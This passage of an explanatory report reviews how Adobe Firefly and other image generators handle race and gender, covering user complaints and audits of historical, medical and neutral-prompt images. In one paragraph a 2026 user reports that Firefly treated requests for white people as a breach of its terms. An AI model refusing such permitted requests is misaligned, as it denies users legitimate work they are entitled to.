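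This is very likely correct. Richard Zhang's test had exposed the same accident in DALL-E 2 three years earlier, and it is hard to see why else a model would put "latinx" on a hand-washing sign. Another volunteer suggested that Firefly had been trained on similar pictures, but signs like that must be rare. But the result shows only how Firefly handled prompts in 2025, and Adobe had replaced its image model more than once since March 2024.

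### Later changes

Adobe has reported several changes since then, none of them specifically about history. It told developers that Image 3 would give greater variety from a single prompt and understand prompts better. Greater variety could make historical errors more common, while better understanding could make them rarer. *Building with everyone is just building better*, an undated Adobe Design article, says that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes for prompts such as "CEO" and "doctor". It says Adobe has since analysed more than 200,000 images and prompts and improved its training sets and the descriptions attached to its pictures. Adobe credited this work with making Firefly "more accurate, inclusive, and inspiring" but published no measurements.

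Regional biasing is still part of the system. Adobe's *Migrating to the Image5 Model* includes the same region field for developers, along with a new "prompt reasoning" setting that can favour quality or speed. Prompt reasoning could in principle recognise that 1945 limits who the soldiers were, as Albergotti hoped better models would, but Adobe doesn't say that it does. Ordinary users still seem to have no equivalent control over region. In June 2024, a user in Japan asked for a way to turn regional matching on or off, but Adobe's list of new Firefly features, last updated in September 2026, doesn't mention one.

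Users have continued to complain both that Firefly forces diversity into its images and that it shows too little. In *STOP FORCING DIVERSITY INTO RESULTS* (2025), a user who makes historical illustrations wrote that three of four pictures showed people of colour even when the prompt asked for white people. The volunteer who replied had experienced the same problem. In an October 2025 post in *Firefly is terrible* (2024), a user wrote that a prompt in German for a German family in a garden produced an Asian family. But in *firefly is incredibly biased to stereotypes* (2025), a user who asked for a "business work team" got only men.

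The newest complaints are also harder to attribute to Adobe's own models. Firefly now offers models from other companies, including Gemini, Imagen, Flux and GPT Image, according to Adobe's *Firefly Image Model 5 Guide*. In April 2026, a user in Canada wrote in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people* (2026) that nine out of ten people in the pictures were Asian and that Firefly treated requests for white people as a breach of its terms. Another user posted a picture Firefly had made from a prompt for a "caucasian male electrician". Neither user named the model, so they may have used different ones.

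## What controlled experiments and audits measured

To measure how often image generators make errors like Firefly's, and to learn which design choices make them more likely, researchers need fixed prompts and many images. Some have run experiments, changing one part of a prompt and comparing the results. Others have run audits, sending the same prompts to a released system and tallying the results. The most detailed experiment on historical accuracy did not include Firefly, and the audits that include it are mostly about medicine.

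### The factuality tax

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how a diversity instruction affects pictures of historical events. They focused on demographic factuality, meaning how closely the race and gender of the people in a picture match those of the event's real participants.

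To build a historical record to compare the pictures with, researchers had the language model GPT-4o list well-known events since 1700 on six continents, along with roles people played in them. Software searched Wikipedia for evidence about who filled each role, and GPT-4o used the retrieved passages to label which racial or gender groups had been present. The final set has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

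For each entry, the team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative people in that role. They then repeated the request with one of two additions. The first asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups. The second said that anyone could fill the role, irrespective of race or gender. A classifier called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each one to one of seven racial groups. The main score for race is

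accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / 7

Suppose only white men filled a role and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian men. The picture correctly includes white men and correctly leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

DALL-E 3 got an average of 64.9% of the seven groups right with no addition, 56.6% with the first and 56.4% with the second, a drop from about 4.5 groups to about 4. With no addition, its pictures contained an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record. This excess rose to 2.0 with the first addition and 2.2 with the second.

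The paper's far more dramatic headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, is the average of four percentage increases for DALL-E 3, two for race and two for gender. Divergence rose by 50% and 63% for race. It rose by about 300% for gender because it started at only 5.2 percentage points, and these increases account for most of the average. One of the gender increases is also doubtful, because the results table gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical scores on all four measures, to two decimal places, for the request for diverse genders. Two different models would almost never produce that, so one row is probably a copying error. The race results don't depend on that row.

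The low starting score also needs explaining, since random guesses about whether each group was present would score 50%. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may already have added variety to DALL-E 3's supposedly neutral pictures, but this can't be the main reason, because Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has no such rewriting, started at 63.7%.

Classifier mistakes probably account for some of it. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) compared FairFace with a second classifier on 5,000 generated pictures, and the two agreed on race 90.8% of the time. If FairFace mislabels one face in ten, an accurate picture of eight white men has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of appearing to include some other group. These mistakes affect pictures made with and without the additions, so the drop between the two scores is more reliable than either score.

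### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues then tried to keep the diversity instruction without losing accuracy. They used a language model to identify who had taken part in the event and add this to the prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. In one version the language model drew only on its training, and in the other it also used passages retrieved from Wikipedia. For comparison, they also tested telling the model to think step by step. The table shows how accurately DALL-E 3 depicted which racial groups were present. Its accuracy with no diversity instruction was 64.9%.

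| Help given | With "diverse groups" | With "irrespective of race" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| The language model's own knowledge | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Retrieved facts more than made up for the loss in accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of it for race but little for gender. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly identify that only men had taken part in an event, then propose ways to change this because the prompt had asked for diversity. The better language understanding that Albergotti hoped for therefore doesn't help if the instructions still put diversity first.

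The advantage of retrieval is probably overstated. The team built the remedy and wrote the answer key using the same search-query method, encyclopedia and language model. A mistake in a Wikipedia passage could therefore appear in both and count as correct. The team also tested the remedy only on DALL-E 3, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 couldn't produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts.

The team could not test Gemini because of Google's pause, and they did not test Firefly. Their results show that a blanket diversity instruction can cause errors like Firefly's, but not that such an instruction caused Firefly's errors in March 2024.

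### Firefly on popes, Vikings and farmers

*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), by Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues in Darmstadt, Germany, came closest to a controlled version of the press tests. The team gave nine image models, including Firefly, 60 short prompts and made 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer" and "ceo", leave race and gender open. Another twenty imply a gender, among them "pope" and "president of the united states". The last twenty imply a race, among them "viking" and "medieval european peasant".

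Nine models were scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, so it falls when a model adds people who shouldn't be there. Recall is the share of the groups that could appear that the model actually shows, so it falls when a model keeps drawing the same kind of person. Nearly all the models had high precision, but many had poor recall. Firefly had the best recall but was the only model with a marked tendency to add groups that didn't belong.

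Firefly also came first on the combined score, called F1, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This doesn't mean that it judged context well. Suppose one generator draws all four of the study's racial categories (African, East Asian, Indian and Western) for every prompt, and another draws only Western people. For "farmer", the first scores 1 and the second 0.4. For "viking", the scores are reversed. For "samurai", the first scores 0.4 and the second 0, because none of its people fit the prompt. On a test that includes samurai and Maasai people, the first generator can therefore beat the second, even though both ignore the prompt.

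The test doesn't settle the question of the German soldiers either. "Wehrmacht soldier" is on the list of prompts that imply a gender, so a soldier of the wrong race may not have counted as an error. Some other labels are questionable, such as "olympic medal winner", which is on the list of prompts that imply a race although people of every race have won Olympic medals. The classifier, a vision-language model called Llava, may also have made errors.

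Friedrich and colleagues tested how to avoid the problem by adding three diversity interventions to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The crudest pushed each picture toward a random race and gender, regardless of the prompt, and put people into pictures where they didn't belong. For the other two, the language model Llama 3 first selected races and genders that fitted the prompt. It repeatedly completed a sentence about what the face of, say, a pope looks like, and both methods used the most common answers. One method then steered the image model toward those features, and the other wrote them into the prompt.

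The version that wrote them into the prompt beat both plain Stable Diffusion and Firefly on precision, recall and the combined score. At least on these 60 prompts, it produced both more variety and fewer misplaced people. Prompt rewriting therefore doesn't have to produce errors such as Black Vikings, and by 2025 a freely available language model could supply much of the judgement needed to avoid them.

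### Firefly's pictures of patients

Medicine is a cleaner test of context than history because some diseases affect only one sex. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025), Wiegand, Jung and colleagues prompted Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney for photos of the faces of patients with one of 29 diseases. They generated 9,060 pictures in February and October 2024. Twelve researchers judged the age, sex, weight and race of the people shown, with at least two rating each picture.

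Firefly and Imagine each showed both men and women as patients with prostate cancer, which only males get, and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The team had identified a defining feature for 14 of the diseases, such as the patient's sex or an onset in childhood. Firefly got this feature right for two diseases, the worst result of the four generators, and Midjourney for nine.

Across all the diseases, however, 49% of Firefly's patients were male, close to the 52% among real patients. A system that aims for an even split on every prompt would get the overall average nearly right but produce absurd results for individual diseases. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that measures against bias may have caused this pattern, though they had no access to the software. The case resembles that of the Founding Fathers, since "a patient with prostate cancer" implies a sex without stating it.

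White people made up 87% of the patients in Firefly's images, compared with 20% of real patients worldwide. That was the highest share of the four generators, ahead of Midjourney at 78%, Bing at 68% and Imagine at 28%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Firefly had hardly any racial diversity intervention.

Joerg and colleagues (2025) audited 4,000 AI-generated pictures of skin diseases made in mid-2024. Dark skin appeared in 38.1% of Firefly's pictures, close to the share of Americans with dark skin, but in only 3.9% to 8.7% of the pictures from three rivals.

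### Why the audits of Firefly disagree

Firefly ranked as the whitest of four generators in one audit and the least white of four in another, although both sets of pictures date from 2024. A change at Adobe is unlikely to explain this, because Wiegand and colleagues made their pictures in two rounds, one before and one after Joerg and colleagues made theirs. One audit measured skin tone and the other measured race, but that difference seems too small to reverse the ranking.

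Location is a more likely explanation. Firefly's regional debiasing matched the people in its images to the population of the user's region, and most of Wiegand's team worked in Munich. If they prompted from there, Firefly would have approximated the German population, for which 87% white is plausible. A team prompting from the United States would have got something like the American population, which is what Joerg and colleagues found. Wiegand and colleagues used eight computers, four browsers and 16 accounts to limit the influence of user data, but this wouldn't have removed the effect of location if all the accounts were in one country. They do not state where the accounts were, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

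The Darmstadt results fit regional matching less well. If Friedrich and colleagues prompted from Germany, regional matching should have given them mostly white people and therefore low recall, yet Firefly had the highest recall of all. They may have connected through another country, or Firefly may have applied a general push for variety to some prompts, as some complaints from Europe suggest. They report neither their location nor the version of Firefly, and an audit of a system that adapts to its user needs both. Repeating any of these three audits from two countries at once would settle much of the disagreement.

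The teams also compared Firefly with different ideals. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the research on fairness in image generators and found that some auditors want equal shares for every group, while others want shares that match real statistics. A set of pictures in which 58% of the people are white would match a population that is 58% white, but it would have 38 percentage points too many white people by the standard of Wiegand's patients and 33 too many if four groups should appear equally often. Smith and colleagues add that most auditors name an ideal without saying how far a system may depart from it before it fails. Adobe has never published such a limit for Firefly.

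### Historical scenes without a diversity intervention

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested how well image models handle history when nobody pushes them toward variety, which the errors reported in March 2024 don't show. They used Flux.1 Schnell and two versions of Stable Diffusion, all open models. They generated 30,000 images by combining 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries.

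No census recorded who listened to music in the 18th century, so the researchers had GPT-4o estimate plausible shares for each race and gender. These estimates are a weak standard. The researchers compared them with published statistics for three subjects and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points, but they checked only gender and continents, not race.

By this standard, the models generally drew too many white people, though less so in images of the 21st century. Flux also drew too many men, even in cooking scenes. The prompts named a century but no country, so the errors probably reflect a Western default, the opposite of the fault in Firefly's pictures of Vikings.

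The models also put modern objects in historical scenes, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Software flagged anachronisms in 20% of one Stable Diffusion version's 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures. These rates are approximate, because the software agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. Scattered mistakes like these fit Adobe's explanation that the technology is generally unreliable much better than the errors reporters found in Firefly do.

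### Newer generators and the return of the default

Audits from 2026 suggest that some leading generators now depict mostly white people when a prompt doesn't specify race, a problem that diversity interventions were supposed to solve. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both. A classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black.

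Of the people Gemini drew, 93.7% were women, while 70.6% of those GPT drew were men. GPT's results depended heavily on small changes in wording. It drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5% of the time for "someone", so testing only one of these phrases would have given a quite different picture of GPT. Gemini drew mostly women for all four phrases.

The reported share of white people may be somewhat too high. Balestrio also measured skin tone, and Gemini's averages for the four prompts fell near the middle of a ten-point scale, which would be unexpected if almost everyone pictured were white. Make-up and warm lighting could explain part of that. He also used both models through the companies' developer interfaces, so the results may not match what people see in the Gemini and ChatGPT apps. Even so, Google's model hardly varied the people it depicted in January 2026,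 whereas in February 2024 it had varied them even where it shouldn't have. The audit can't show whether Google removed its earlier intervention or built a new model that never had one.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used prompts that hint at race without naming it. They asked Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell for people with particular jobs, surnames or home towns, making 100 pictures for each of 150 prompts, and compared the results with US census data. Their measure of the gap is

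distance = ½ × sum over groups of |share in pictures − share in census|

Flux and Imagen both averaged a distance of 0.31 from the census, meaning that 31% of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match it. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.45. All three generated too few Black people, and Imagen generated only 172 in 15,000 pictures, about 1%. Stable Diffusion also generated too few white people and too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO". An AI classifier assigned the races, and it often disagreed with human raters about who looked Hispanic.

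These prompts resemble historical ones because the model has to infer from a name or place who is likely to appear. All three models did this well for surnames with a strong national association, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, where the distance was below 0.1. They did worse with the surname Charles, for which they showed too few Black people, and Imagen greatly overstated the share of white people in Baltimore. Current models appear to infer race correctly when the prompt contains a strong clue and to rely on their defaults when the clue is weaker. "Viking" is about as strong a clue as "Schmidt", so a model should rarely get a Viking's race wrong unless it has been adjusted to diversify its images.

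None of these studies measured Adobe's own current models. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators, but the consumer platforms it lists are those of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. It studied how attractive the faces looked, using prompts that specified race. The 2026 results bear on Firefly indirectly, because Firefly now offers other companies' models, and a customer who asks for "a person" may get a varied set of people or a nearly all-white one depending on the model selected.
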